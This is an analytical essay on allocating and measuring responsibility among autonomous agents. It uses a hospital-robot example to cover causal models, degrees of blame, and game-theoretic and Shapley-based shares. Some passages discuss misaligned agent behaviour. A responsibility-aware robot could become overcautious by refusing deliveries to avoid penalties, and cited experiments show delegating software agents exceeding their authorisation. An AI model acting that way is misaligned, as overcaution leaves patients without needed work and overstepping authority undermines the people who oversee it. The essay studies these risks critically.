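### Duties outside the contracts

Engineers can object that they already allocate duties through redundancy analysis and assume-guarantee contracts. Rival firms can agree to such contracts too, so separate ownership need not be an obstacle. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) partly supports the objection, because engineers can still trace behaviour to a particular agent in a complex system if they can specify what each agent will do in enough detail and hold those specifications fixed.

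Suppose, however, that robot B stops in the lift with a flat battery while robot A waits below with antibiotics. B has broken its contract and A's guarantee has lapsed, but somebody still has to deliver the antibiotics. The hospital could add a rule that a porter must take over from any robot that has waited for five minutes. Before writing the rule, somebody would have to ask whether a porter is on duty at night, how the porter would find out about the problem, and who would check that the porter went. These questions are about who is able to act, who is obliged to act and who is accountable. The hospital can record the answers in contracts, which may be the best place for them, but it has to work them out first.

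Promises are harder to fix in advance for software agents. *Legal Responsibilities* observes that the design specification of such systems in effect changes with each user request, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that vague instructions in ordinary language give agents more discretion over how they carry out a task. If a manager tells an agent to "sort out" a late delivery, no promise covers whether the agent may cancel someone else's delivery. *Legal Responsibilities* also warns that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique end. This is also a problem for Yazdanpanah and colleagues, who want it to be possible to determine at every moment who accounts for a failure.

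### Established principles

Pan and colleagues argue that established reliability principles are still a usable foundation for AI systems, but they also call for new measurements and safeguards. They would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restrict its access as if it were an untrusted computer account. They advise against treating the agent as "the accountable control itself" and would instead place the control in an external gate that the agent cannot waive.

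The hospital has a good engineering reason not to rely on robot A alone to judge whether it may enter an operating theatre. A single fault in A could cause both the wrong judgment and the wrong movement. A door that opens only with separate permission is unlikely to fail at the same time for the same reason.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues can accept the locked door, because they do not propose removing outside controls. They can also point out that such controls only stop actions. The door keeps A out of the theatre but does not deliver A's medicines. Delivering them requires another agent that can take over and knows that it must.

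The two groups disagree less about what designers should do than the objection implies. Pan and colleagues rely on a NIST risk management framework whose governance function covers accountability and control of changes. They also list unclear escalation paths (uncertainty about whom to alert) among the conditions that affect how failures develop. A reliability programme of this kind already includes some reasoning about responsibility.

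Other safety researchers take a similar middle position. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, write that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes, but engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still find gaps compared with conventional safety-critical systems, and think a combination of extensions may partly reduce them.

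### Responsibility and fault tolerance

A sceptic could say that "responsibility" is just a new name for fault tolerance, the ability of a system to carry on when a part fails. The sceptic is right about the example of the three software agents. The advice to designers stays the same if we replace "responsible for updating the value" with "able to update the value", and Yazdanpanah and colleagues themselves describe the improved design as having redundancy.

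A method for coordinating two machines may not work the same way when one of the agents is a person. Suppose a surgeon and a surgical robot can both stop a bleed. If each waits for the other, the patient keeps bleeding, and if both act at once, they may collide. Between two machines, engineers would solve this by making one the primary and the other a standby that takes over when the primary's signal stops. This arrangement assigns a duty, even if engineers don't call it one. A surgeon cannot serve as a standby in the same way, because she has to know that the duty has passed to her, have time to act on it, and not be busy with a more urgent one.

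It also changes the advice when the agents have different owners. Robot B may be physically able to carry A's load, but doing so would use up its battery for a competitor's benefit, and B's firm may have told it to refuse. A redundancy calculation that counts B as a spare would then be wrong. To correct it, the hospital has to find out what B's firm has agreed to do and what happens to the firm if it breaks that agreement.

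Software agents can complete their tasks and still exceed their authority. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more violations of authorisation in some centralised hierarchies, even when the agents completed more of their work. Someone who measured only completed tasks would have judged the longer chains to be an improvement.

### Designers who reason and agents that reason

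Yazdanpanah and colleagues make a weaker claim, that designers need methods for reasoning about responsibility, and a stronger one, that the agents need to do this reasoning too.

The weak claim holds up well where control is shared or ownership is divided. In the hospital example, the antibiotics stay downstairs unless somebody has thought about who takes over. It is still uncertain whether designers need new formal methods for this, or only the existing ones plus a careful meeting with everyone involved. In a closed fleet with one owner, redundancy analysis and contracts probably cover most of what the weak claim requires.

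The weak claim does not require machines to bear responsibility. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a care-home robot that adapts to residents' preferences and one day, for no discernible reason, lifts a man so hard that it wrenches his shoulders. Nobody foresaw or controlled this. She argues that the people who delegated the task are still morally responsible, both those who put the robot to work and those who designed and approved it, and that they are also blameworthy if they were negligent or if the robot's purpose did not morally justify the risk. Porter allows that future systems might share some of this responsibility.

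The strong claim also requires that duties sometimes have to change when no person or central program can reassign them. If robot C breaks down at three in the morning, the hospital's dispatch software can send A instead, and A only has to obey. The robots would have to decide among themselves which one takes over if the network were down, or if the three firms refused to let one dispatcher command their robots. Separate ownership makes such cases more likely, but the papers do not show how common they are.

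Yazdanpanah and colleagues imagine a "responsibility-aware" agent with an extra unit that adjusts the value of each action for the responsibility it may bring. They give no formula. A simple version would be

adjusted value = value − p × d × s,

where p is the probability of harm, d is the agent's degree of responsibility for it, and s is the penalty.

Suppose a shortcut through a crowded ward is worth 8 points to a robot but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury, with a penalty of 10,000 points. If the robot bears full responsibility, its expected penalty is 10 points, so it takes the long way round. If it shares responsibility equally with another agent, its expected penalty falls to 5 points and it takes the shortcut, although the risk to patients is the same. Yazdanpanah and colleagues recommend shared responsibility as a source of resilience, but it can make each agent more reckless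 if sharing a task also means sharing the blame. Designers could avoid this by applying the full penalty to every agent, but then degrees of responsibility would no longer affect an agent's choices. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops a formal account of agents that weigh expected reward against responsibility in this way.

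Yazdanpanah and colleagues expect responsibility-aware agents to be more prudent, but prudent agents are not always reliable. A robot that can refuse doubtful deliveries can avoid every penalty for harm by leaving the medicines in the pharmacy. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) cite political scientists who found that accountability makes people more cautious about change and risk. Cranefield and Oren think rational software agents should escape this problem, but a rational agent would still choose to be too cautious if the penalties covered injuries and not missed deliveries.

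Cranefield and Oren defend a newer form of the strong claim, in which software agents give accounts of their conduct and demand them from others. They argue that accountability benefits the system, rather than only satisfying a human wish to feel in charge. An agent that expects sanctions will put more effort into the goals it is accountable for, and it can explain when a failure was beyond its control. After a late delivery, for instance, the hospital's scheduling agent might question robot A, learn that the lift was blocked and send A a new route. A technician could make the same correction after reading A's log, though probably later.

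Their evidence comes mainly from human institutions, such as those of ancient Athens, where elected officials had to justify their conduct to the assembly ten times a year and could face exile or death. A penalty affects a software agent only if the designer builds it into the agent's goals, and a designer who can do that could simply give the task more weight. Accountability between agents would be more useful if a robot's buyer, such as the hospital, rather than its designer, had to correct its priorities after the purchase.

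## Formal models of responsibility for what has happened

A designer who wants to penalise a robot in proportion to its degree of responsibility needs a rule for calculating that degree. Computer scientists have proposed several such rules for outcomes that have already occurred. Most of these rules first use a structural causal model, a set of equations that describes how each event depends on others, to identify which events caused the outcome.

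### The "but for" test and the poisoned canteen

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) introduces these models with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, M be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and F be 1 if the forest burns, with each variable 0 otherwise. If either event is enough to start a fire, the equation is F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, it is F = min(L, M). The equations work in one direction only, so a change in L can change F, but a fire started by a volcano does not make lightning strike. Separate "exogenous" variables represent whatever the model takes as given, such as the arsonist's state of mind.

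The modeller finds out what would have happened without the match by setting M to 0, keeping the other equations unchanged and solving them again. The "but for" test counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In the wet forest, the match and the lightning both pass the test. In the dry forest, neither passes if both occurred, just as none of the three people who poisoned the lake would pass.

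A harder case from philosophy involves a traveller who crosses a desert with one canteen of water. One enemy poisons the water. A second enemy, unaware of the poison, shoots a hole in the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. Neither enemy's act passes the test, because the traveller would still have died of thirst without the poison, and the poison would have killed him if the canteen had not been shot. The usual verdict is that the second enemy killed the traveller, since the traveller never drank the poison, though some philosophers hold that neither enemy caused his death.

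Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive test, in which the modeller may change other variables before asking whether the outcome depends on an event. In the dry forest, if we suppose the lightning did not strike, the fire depends on the match, so the match is a cause. The lightning is a cause by the same reasoning.

In the canteen example, the model needs a variable for whether the traveller drinks poison, which happens only if the water is poisoned and the canteen has no hole. In fact he drank none. If we hold that variable at "no" and remove the hole, he survives, so the hole is a cause of his death. If we remove the hole and let the variable change, his death depends on the poison, but only because he now drinks it. Halpern and Pearl's definition requires that, with the hole still removed, he die even when the variable is set back to "no". He survives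 in that case, so the poisoning is not a cause.

*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) uses a version of this case to test an automated check of accountability. It models the canteen as a stored value (filled, contaminated or broken) that determines which path the program takes. The paper says that its notion of causation works well on such cases, but that it is unclear what a program's path would correspond to outside software. For example, the nurse who steps in front of the robot has no such path, although the robot's software does.

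### Degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl's definition answers only yes or no. In an election that a candidate wins 11–0, it counts each of the 11 voters as a cause of the victory, exactly as it counts each of the six supporters in a 6–5 win. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that the modeller must change before the outcome depends on the event. The degree is 0 if the event is not a cause. In the 6–5 election, any supporter could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before one supporter's vote matters, so each has degree 1/6.

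The hospital's medicine round works like an election in which two of three votes are enough. Each robot's variable is 1 if it arrives and 0 if it stops on the way, and the round succeeds if the three variables add up to at least 2. If all three robots arrive, the round's success does not depend on A, because B and C would have been enough. It would depend on A if B had stopped. Only that one change is needed to make A's arrival necessary, so A's degree of responsibility for the success is 1/2.

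| Robots that arrive | Outcome | Degree of each robot that arrived | Degree of each robot that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | success | 1/2 | – |
| 2 | success | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | failure | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | failure | – | 1/2 |

The degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a fixed total. They also ignore how much each agent contributed. If a porch can hold 99 pounds, and one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100, either load would break it and each person has degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the variables, which would change the degrees to 9/10 and 1/10. (Their own version of the example has a porch that holds 999 pounds, but in that case both loads are necessary and both degrees should be 1.)

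### What the degrees show about fault tolerance

Chockler and Halpern point out that the degree can measure fault tolerance. If n robots set out, the round needs m of them, and all arrive, then each has degree

1/(n − m + 1),

and n − m is the number of failures that the round can tolerate. With three robots the degree is 1/2 and the round tolerates one failure. With four robots it is 1/3 and the round tolerates two. Yazdanpanah and colleagues want to use degrees of responsibility to measure resilience, and for successful rounds this definition does what they need.

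The formula works because the robots are interchangeable. If all three use the same lift, each robot still has degree 1/2 for a successful round, but the lift has degree 1, because the round fails whenever the lift does. Designers have to look at the component with the highest degree to find out how many failures such a system tolerates.

A robot's degree of responsibility for a failed round depends on how far the round was from succeeding, not on whether the hospital sent a spare, so it does not measure fault tolerance. If the hospital sends three robots, one of them a spare, and all three stop, each has degree 1/2. If it sends only two, with no spare, and both stop, each also has degree 1/2.

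This makes the degree an awkward basis for penalties. When two of the three robots stop, each has degree 1 for the failure. If the third also stops, the degree for each of the first two falls to 1/2, so a penalty proportional to the degree would be halved even though more robots stopped. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American injury law works differently in some cases. In those cases, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink just because someone else also caused the injury, and the victim may be able to recover the full cost from whichever wrongdoer can pay.

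Neither degree reveals a common cause of failure. In the earlier calculation, a shared fault in the robots' navigation software raised the number of failed rounds from about 0.3 to 1.2 in 1,000. Each robot's degree for a successful round is 1/2 with or without the shared fault, because the definition counts how many robots would have to stop and ignores how likely they are to stop together. The modeller can add a variable for the shared software, which then has degree 1 for every successful round. But someone must first know or suspect that the three firms use the same software.

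### Blame and what the agent knew

The degree of responsibility assumes that the modeller knows all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame for an agent that had to act without knowing them. List the situations that the agent considered possible before it acted, work out the degree of responsibility its action would have in each, and take the average weighted by the agent's probabilities:

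blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it).

In a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have degree 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has degree of blame 1/10.

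Suppose a technician at the hospital takes robot A out of service one evening. She thinks there is a 90% chance that B and C are both working and a 10% chance that B has broken down. If both are working, the round succeeds and there is no failure to blame her for. If B has broken down, withdrawing A makes the round fail, and her degree of responsibility is 1. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.1. It is still 0.1 if B turns out to have broken down, although her degree of responsibility is then 1.

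A lawyer for the hospital might reply that a screen in the corridor showed B's fault and that she should have looked at it. Her degree of blame is 1 relative to what she should have known. Chockler and Halpern's definition works with either what an agent actually knew or what the agent should have known, and they leave the choice to the courts. The choice also matters for machines, because if only a robot's actual information counted, its manufacturer could reduce the robot's blame by giving it fewer sensors.

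One can also calculate blame from what people know after the event. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so before anyone is ill the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is one in three. The farmer's degree of blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

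The same arithmetic converts failure rates into degrees of blame. Robot A's failures rose from 1 in 1,000 trips to 20 in 1,000 after nurses began to cut across its path. If the new habit never prevents a failure, it made the difference in 19 of every 20 failures since then, so the habit's degree of blame for any one of those failures is 0.95. The calculation does not settle whether the nurses or the firm whose robot led them to form the habit should be held responsible.

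Blame in this sense is narrower than blameworthiness in ordinary speech. Chockler and Halpern leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, both of which they consider necessary for a moral judgment. They say President Truman was without question partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally would also require comparing it with his other options.

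### Decisions in sequence

Robots in a hospital make many decisions, one after another, and each robot sees only some of what the others have done. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) represents such situations as decision trees. At each branching point, an agent makes a choice, a random event occurs with known probabilities, or something happens whose probability nobody knows. The tree also shows which points an agent cannot tell apart.

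Hiller and colleagues score each decision by how much it raised the risk of a bad outcome. They regard raising a risk as a reason for responsibility separate from causing harm. An agent can raise a risk without causing harm, as in a failed attempt.

One of their examples is a driverless car approaching a deer. If the car swerves, it avoids a crash with probability p, taken here as 0.4. If it drives straight on, it crashes only if the deer stays where it is, and nobody knows how likely that is. Their "risk" measure compares each action with the best alternative in the case where the action looks worst. For swerving, that is the case where the deer moves. The car then has a 0.6 probability of a crash that driving on would have avoided, so swerving scores 0.6. For driving on, it is the case where the deer stays. The car then certainly crashes, whereas swerving would have crashed with probability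 0.6, so driving on scores 0.4. Their "negligence" measure subtracts the lower of the two scores from each, since the car could not have done better than that. Driving on then scores 0 and swerving scores 0.2.

They also need a rule for combining the scores of several decisions. An operator who keeps using a machine despite a warning, with a 90% chance of disaster each time, might score 0.9 for each decision. Adding the scores would give 1.8 after two decisions, which is outside the scale. Hiller and colleagues instead use

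total = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…,

which gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Repairing the machine afterwards does not lower the total. They prove that only this rule meets four conditions: the total responds linearly to each score, it does not depend on who acted or when, a decision that scores 0 changes nothing, and one that scores 1 makes the total 1. They admit that one might object to the linearity condition as strong and rather technical.

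Some reasonable conditions on a measure of responsibility are incompatible. Suppose two driverless cars approach each other on a two-lane street and pass safely only if both move to their own right or both to their own left. The first car has begun to move right, but the second cannot see this yet. If the second goes left, it will certainly crash, so that choice seems to deserve a score of 1. If it goes right, it will certainly not crash, so that choice seems to deserve 0. Had the first car moved left, the two scores would be reversed. But the second car cannot distinguish these situations, and it seems unfair to score the same action differently because of something the car could not know. No measure can meet all three conditions.

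Hiller and colleagues prove a similar result for whole sequences of decisions. If a measure treats situations alike when the agent cannot tell them apart, it cannot both guarantee every group of agents a way to avoid responsibility and hold some group responsible for every bad outcome that was neither inevitable nor due to chance. In the example with the two cars, the risk measure gives each car a score of 1 whichever way it turns. The negligence measure gives each car 0 either way, so neither bears any responsibility for the crash.

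A traffic rule would solve this problem for the two cars. If both have a duty to keep right, each can avoid responsibility by doing so, and every crash will involve a car that did not. The scores cannot reflect such a rule, because they are computed only from the tree, which contains no duties. This supports one part of Yazdanpanah and colleagues' argument, that it is easier to determine who answers for a failure if somebody has allocated the duties beforehand.

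### The cost of the calculation

Calculating a degree of responsibility is easy for three interchangeable robots, but in general it requires searching through combinations of changes. With 20 other variables that each have two possible values, there are about a million sets of variables to consider, and with 100 there are more than 10³⁰.

Chockler and Halpern show that a program can search for k in fewer steps by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. At each step, the program must still answer a hard question, such as whether changing at most four variables would be enough. If all variables have two values, these questions belong to the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find. If variables can have more values, the questions belong to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Computing blame is at least as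 hard, because it requires computing a degree of responsibility for every situation the agent considered possible.

These results concern the worst case, and many real models are simpler. In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) give an algorithm for their own definition of cause. It runs quickly if each variable depends directly on only a few others and the chains of causes are short. They tested it on random models with up to 20 variables, which would be enough to model a medicine round but probably not a busy street.

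Faster tools exist, but some ignore causal structure. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. SHAP, a popular method for explaining a model's predictions, divides the responsibility roughly equally between her gender and her credit, although the bank never looked at her credit. The "but for" test also fails, because it finds no cause. The bank would still have rejected Alice for her credit if she were a man, and for her gender if she had good credit.

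Urbaniak and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with random sampling. They estimate the proportion of combinations of changes that make the outcome depend on an event, rather than asking whether any combination does, and they can give unlikely combinations less weight. Their scores agreed with Halpern's definition in all ten checks on a small artificial model, and the method still worked on models too large for an exact search. However, it can miss a dependence that appears only in rare combinations, which may be the kind an engineer needs to find to explain a rare failure. In the worst case, finding such a dependence takes as much work as the full search.

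### Who chooses the variables

One objection to these methods is that their results depend on what the modeller includes. If a model of a patient's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, it cannot identify smoking as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) add that the choice of equations can also greatly affect the conclusions.

In the canteen case, the choice of model can greatly change the degrees of responsibility. A model with variables only for the poison, the hole and the death gives each enemy degree 1/2. If the model also includes whether the traveller drinks poison, the second enemy has degree 1 and the first has 0. The modeller may then rule out far-fetched suppositions, such as a thirsty man who has an intact canteen of poisoned water and does not drink. This returns the second enemy to 1/2 and leaves the first at 0. Chockler and Halpern obtain the same three results for two children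 who throw rocks at a bottle, where one child's rock arrives first. They add that standard legal practice would probably hold the other child partly responsible, whatever the model.

Researchers also disagree about the definition of a cause. Suppose the hospital's control software sends robot A by the east lift, but A would also have arrived by the west lift. According to Lee and Bareinboim, Halpern and Pearl's definition wrongly counts the software's choice of lift as a cause of A's arrival. An earlier definition avoids this mistake but fails on cases like the canteen. Lee and Bareinboim say that, as far as they know, their definition is the first in this framework to classify all the standard cases correctly. But it can do so only if the model includes the intermediate steps, such as whether the traveller drank, so the result still depends on the modeller's choices.

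Halpern accepts that there may be no single right model, but he sees this as an advantage because people who use formal models to argue about responsibility have to state how their descriptions of the events differ. He notes that informal and legal arguments are often about these differences anyway. His reply is convincing when the people involved want to find out what happened, as engineers at a single firm usually do.

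The three robot firms have more reason to choose variables that suit them. After a failed round, B's firm might leave out its own decision to postpone a battery replacement and include the nurse who blocked the corridor. All three firms might prefer a model without their shared navigation software. The hospital could require the firms to agree on the variables and equations before the robots start work, just as anyone making a reliability claim has to state the operating envelope in advance. This would prevent the firms from adjusting the model after a failure, but the model would omit any cause that nobody had thought of.

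## Formal models for assigning responsibility in advance

The hospital can ask what caused a failed round after it happens, but before the next round it needs to know which robots can make sure that the medicines arrive. Logicians answer such questions by using models of games to work out what each group of agents can bring about by choosing its actions together.

### Groups that can prevent a failure

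*Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings* (Bulling and Dastani, 2013) defines a group as responsible for an outcome if its members can together prevent that outcome, whatever everyone else does. The group must also be minimal, meaning it would lose this power if any member left.

Suppose each hospital robot can either go or stop, and the outcome to prevent is a failed round. No robot can prevent it alone. A and B can prevent it by both going, whatever C does. The other two pairs can do the same, so three groups meet the definition. All three robots together can also prevent it, but they are not a minimal group, because any two of them are enough.

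Bulling and Dastani call such groups "weakly responsible" and reserve "responsible" for a group that is contained in every other group with the same power. If a blocked corridor stops C, only A and B together can secure the round, so that pair is responsible in the stricter sense.

These definitions are based on what agents can do, not on what they ought to do. In one of Bulling and Dastani's examples, two drivers will crash if both drive on. Either driver can prevent the crash by waiting, and a relative of the second driver can prevent it by poisoning him so that he cannot drive. Under the model, the relative who poisons nobody is therefore as responsible for the crash as the drivers. Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that their notion has no moral content. They also say that it is not forward-looking, because it does not oblige anyone to act, or backward-looking, because the outcome may never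 occur.

Later researchers call this power forward-looking responsibility when it concerns the future. Van de Poel and Sand mean more by the term, because their responsible person also has a duty to see to the result. A list of capable groups is a useful first step for the hospital, since it should not give a duty to a group that cannot carry it out. The hospital still has to choose one of the groups and tell that group about its duty.

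Agents may also give up their power to avoid responsibility. Bulling and Dastani mention political parties that could jointly block a law but stay away from the vote. A robot firm could similarly let its robot's battery run down before a round the firm would rather avoid.

### Knowing which plan works

The ability to prevent a failure is of little use to an agent that does not know how to use it. Suppose one of the hospital's two lifts is out of service and robot A cannot tell which. The working lift would take A upstairs, so an observer who knows which one works would say that A can deliver. But A has to choose without knowing, and neither lift is certain to get it upstairs.

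*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) makes the same point with a game of drawing straws. One straw would save the person drawing, but they cannot see which one. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) count a group as blamable for an outcome if the group had a strategy to prevent it. In later work, they also considered whether the agents knew what that strategy was.

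Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, build this condition into their definition. They use "uniform" strategies, in which an agent takes the same action in all situations that it cannot tell apart. A group has forward-looking responsibility for preventing an outcome if

1. it has a uniform joint strategy that avoids the outcome whatever the other agents do, and
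2. no smaller group within it has such a strategy.

Robot A fails the first condition in the lift example, but it would meet it if the lifts sent it their status. Designers can therefore make an agent responsible by giving it information, without changing its motors or wheels.

The exact form of the knowledge condition is still unsettled. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* finds that one natural way of adding it gives the wrong verdict even in a small example with a single agent. The 2019 definition also leaves out how the members of a group agree on a plan. If robots A and B both need a narrow lift, they can succeed if A goes first or if B goes first. Under this definition, the pair has the power to succeed, even though the robots may follow different plans and block each other. Yazdanpanah and colleagues say they set aside communication between agents, which such a pair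 often lacks.

Their model does deal with agents that give up their power. It covers plans of several steps, as did an earlier version (Yazdanpanah and Dastani, 2016) that assumed perfect information. In the 2019 model, a group is responsible after the event exactly when it had forward-looking responsibility at some earlier point. Suppose C's firm lets C's battery run down, B breaks down, and the round fails. C could no longer help when the round began. But if a charger was free an hour earlier, A and C could have secured the round then, so they still count as a responsible group. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), Baier, Funke and Majumdar also prove a theorem that relates forward-looking responsibility to responsibility after the event, for games with imperfect information.

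Judging agents by their power to prevent an outcome can give different answers from judging them by whether they caused it. In the poisoned canteen case, neither enemy could have saved the traveller alone, but together they could have saved him by both doing nothing. Yazdanpanah and colleagues therefore assign each enemy half of the responsibility, whereas under a detailed causal model the one who made the hole bears all of it.

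### Shares of responsibility and spare robots

To determine each member's share of a group's responsibility, Yazdanpanah and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that gives each agent its average marginal contribution. If the agents join a group one at a time, one agent's arrival first gives the group the power to prevent the outcome. An agent's share is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is that agent.

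If any two of three robots can secure the round, the second to join always makes the group capable. Each robot is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a share of 1/3. If the blocked corridor stops C, the group becomes capable when the later of A and B joins, so A and B each have a share of 1/2 and C has a share of 0.

A larger example concerns a king whose four visitors can each drop a pill into his wine. N and E have 1 and 3 grams of a poison, while W and S have 3 and 5 grams of its antidote. Each gram of one cancels a gram of the other, and a surplus of 4 grams of either will kill him. All four drop their pills, and he dies of the surplus antidote. Before anyone acted, four minimal groups could have guaranteed his survival: N and S, E and S, W and S, or N, E and W together. For instance, if W drops his pill and S keeps his, the wine is safe whatever N and E do. The Shapley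 value gives S a share of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. N and W have equal shares, although W's pill is three times as heavy, because an agent's share depends on which groups can guarantee survival only once the agent joins them, not on the size of its dose.

In their position paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues treat partial degrees of responsibility as a sign of resilience. The example of the hospital's robots shows that Shapley shares do not support this claim.

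| What the round needs | Minimal capable groups | Shapley shares of A, B, C | Robot failures tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one robot | A; B; C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 |
| Any two robots | AB; AC; BC | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| Any two robots, but C is blocked | AB | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 |
| All three robots | ABC | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |

Every share in the table is partial, but the number of failures the round tolerates ranges from zero to two. Interchangeable robots must have equal shares that add up to 1, so three such robots have 1/3 each, however many the round needs. A low share may mean that others can replace the agent, or only that the agent needs their help. In the position paper's example, either of two software agents could update a stored value, so each can replace the other, but their shares would be the same if both had to act.

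An agent with a full share is a single point of failure, because it can secure the result alone and no group can do so without it. But partial shares don't guarantee that there is a spare. The Chockler–Halpern degree for a successful round is more informative here, since it is 1/2 with one spare and 1 with none.

Designers can also work out fault tolerance from the list of capable groups. They look for the smallest set of robots that includes at least one member of every group, because losing that set would leave no group intact. For the three pairs, this set has two robots, so the round tolerates one failure. If AB is the only group, losing A alone makes the round fail. Bulling and Dastani's related notions of "crucial" and "necessary" members pick out agents that a group cannot replace.

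### Weighing reward against responsibility

The models so far consider a group only if it can guarantee a result, but real brakes and batteries sometimes fail. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* uses probabilities instead of guarantees. An agent bears responsibility for a bad outcome if it belongs to a group whose strategies together guarantee the outcome, and the other members' strategies alone do not.

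To measure an agent's degree of responsibility, the paper assigns each group J of agents a value v(J), the probability of the bad outcome if the members of J keep to their chosen strategies and all other agents do their best to prevent it. The agent's degree is its Shapley share of these values, which is how much its choice adds to the probability on average. The paper calls this responsibility "backward", but an agent can calculate it before acting because it depends only on the agents' strategies.

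Its running example has two driverless cars approaching a snowy junction. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2. If car 2 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.6. They crash if neither stops. If both cars brake, the probability of a crash is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so v of the empty group is 0.12. Suppose neither brakes. Then v is 0.6 for car 1 alone, 0.2 for car 2 alone and 1 for both, and the degrees are

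car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64,

car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

Car 1 has the higher degree because it had the better chance of stopping. The degrees add up to 0.88, which is the part of the risk the cars could have avoided. The remaining 0.12 is due to the snow and is assigned to neither car. The paper gives the first and last rows of the following table, and the other two follow from the same definition.

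| Car 1 | Car 2 | Probability of a crash | Degree of car 1 | Degree of car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | brakes | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| brakes | drives on | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| drives on | brakes | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 |
| drives on | drives on | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

A responsibility-aware car then chooses its strategy to maximise

utility = expected reward − λ × degree,

where λ sets how much responsibility matters compared with reward. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own.

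The choice of λ can decide whether both cars brake. Suppose driving on saves each car time worth 1 point, crashes have no other effect on reward, and λ is 10. Car 1's penalty for driving on would be at least 4.8 points, so it brakes whatever car 2 does. If car 1 brakes, car 2's penalty for driving on is only 0.8 points, so it drives on, and the probability of a crash is 0.20. If λ is 20, car 2's penalty rises to 1.6 points, both cars brake, and the probability falls to 0.12. Car 2 needs the larger λ because its brakes are worse, so its choice makes less difference to the risk. A designer who tested the penalty only on cars with good brakes would probably set λ too low.

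The paper proves that the degrees add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that agents with identical contributions receive equal degrees, and that an agent whose choice makes no difference receives 0. It also proves that a computer can calculate the degrees and check statements about them using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The same holds for finding an equilibrium when the goal is to reach or avoid some state. These results assume that each agent chooses its action based only on the current state.

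No experiment tests whether responsibility-aware agents are more reliable. The paper's equilibrium example also contradicts its definition. The example gives car 1 a degree of responsibility of 0 whatever the cars do, but under the definition the degree is 0.64 if neither car brakes.

### Planning to avoid responsibility

An agent can also use responsibility to choose a plan without knowing any probabilities. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) distinguish active responsibility (making an outcome certain) from passive responsibility (letting it happen when one could have prevented it). An agent "anticipates" responsibility if its plan would make it responsible under at least one combination of starting conditions and other agents' plans.

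They prove that agents can sometimes coordinate in this way without communicating. If every agent follows a plan that could not leave it passively responsible for missing a goal, the group achieves the goal whenever that is possible. In the hospital, the goal is for at least two robots to arrive. If robot A goes and the round still fails, A could not have saved it by stopping, so going carries no anticipated responsibility. Stopping does, because exactly one other robot might arrive, and A could then have saved the round by going. All three robots reason this way and go, so the round succeeds, although no robot could have guaranteed this alone.

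However, such a plan may not exist. In Parker and colleagues' example, two cars approach a junction and collide if they enter it together. Suppose their goal is for both to cross safely. Whatever moment car 1 plans to enter, car 2 may have planned to enter then too, in which case car 1 would have done better to choose another. If car 1 never enters, it fails to cross. Every plan therefore carries some anticipated responsibility, and the theorem does not help. The cars need a signal or a traffic rule that gives one of them priority.

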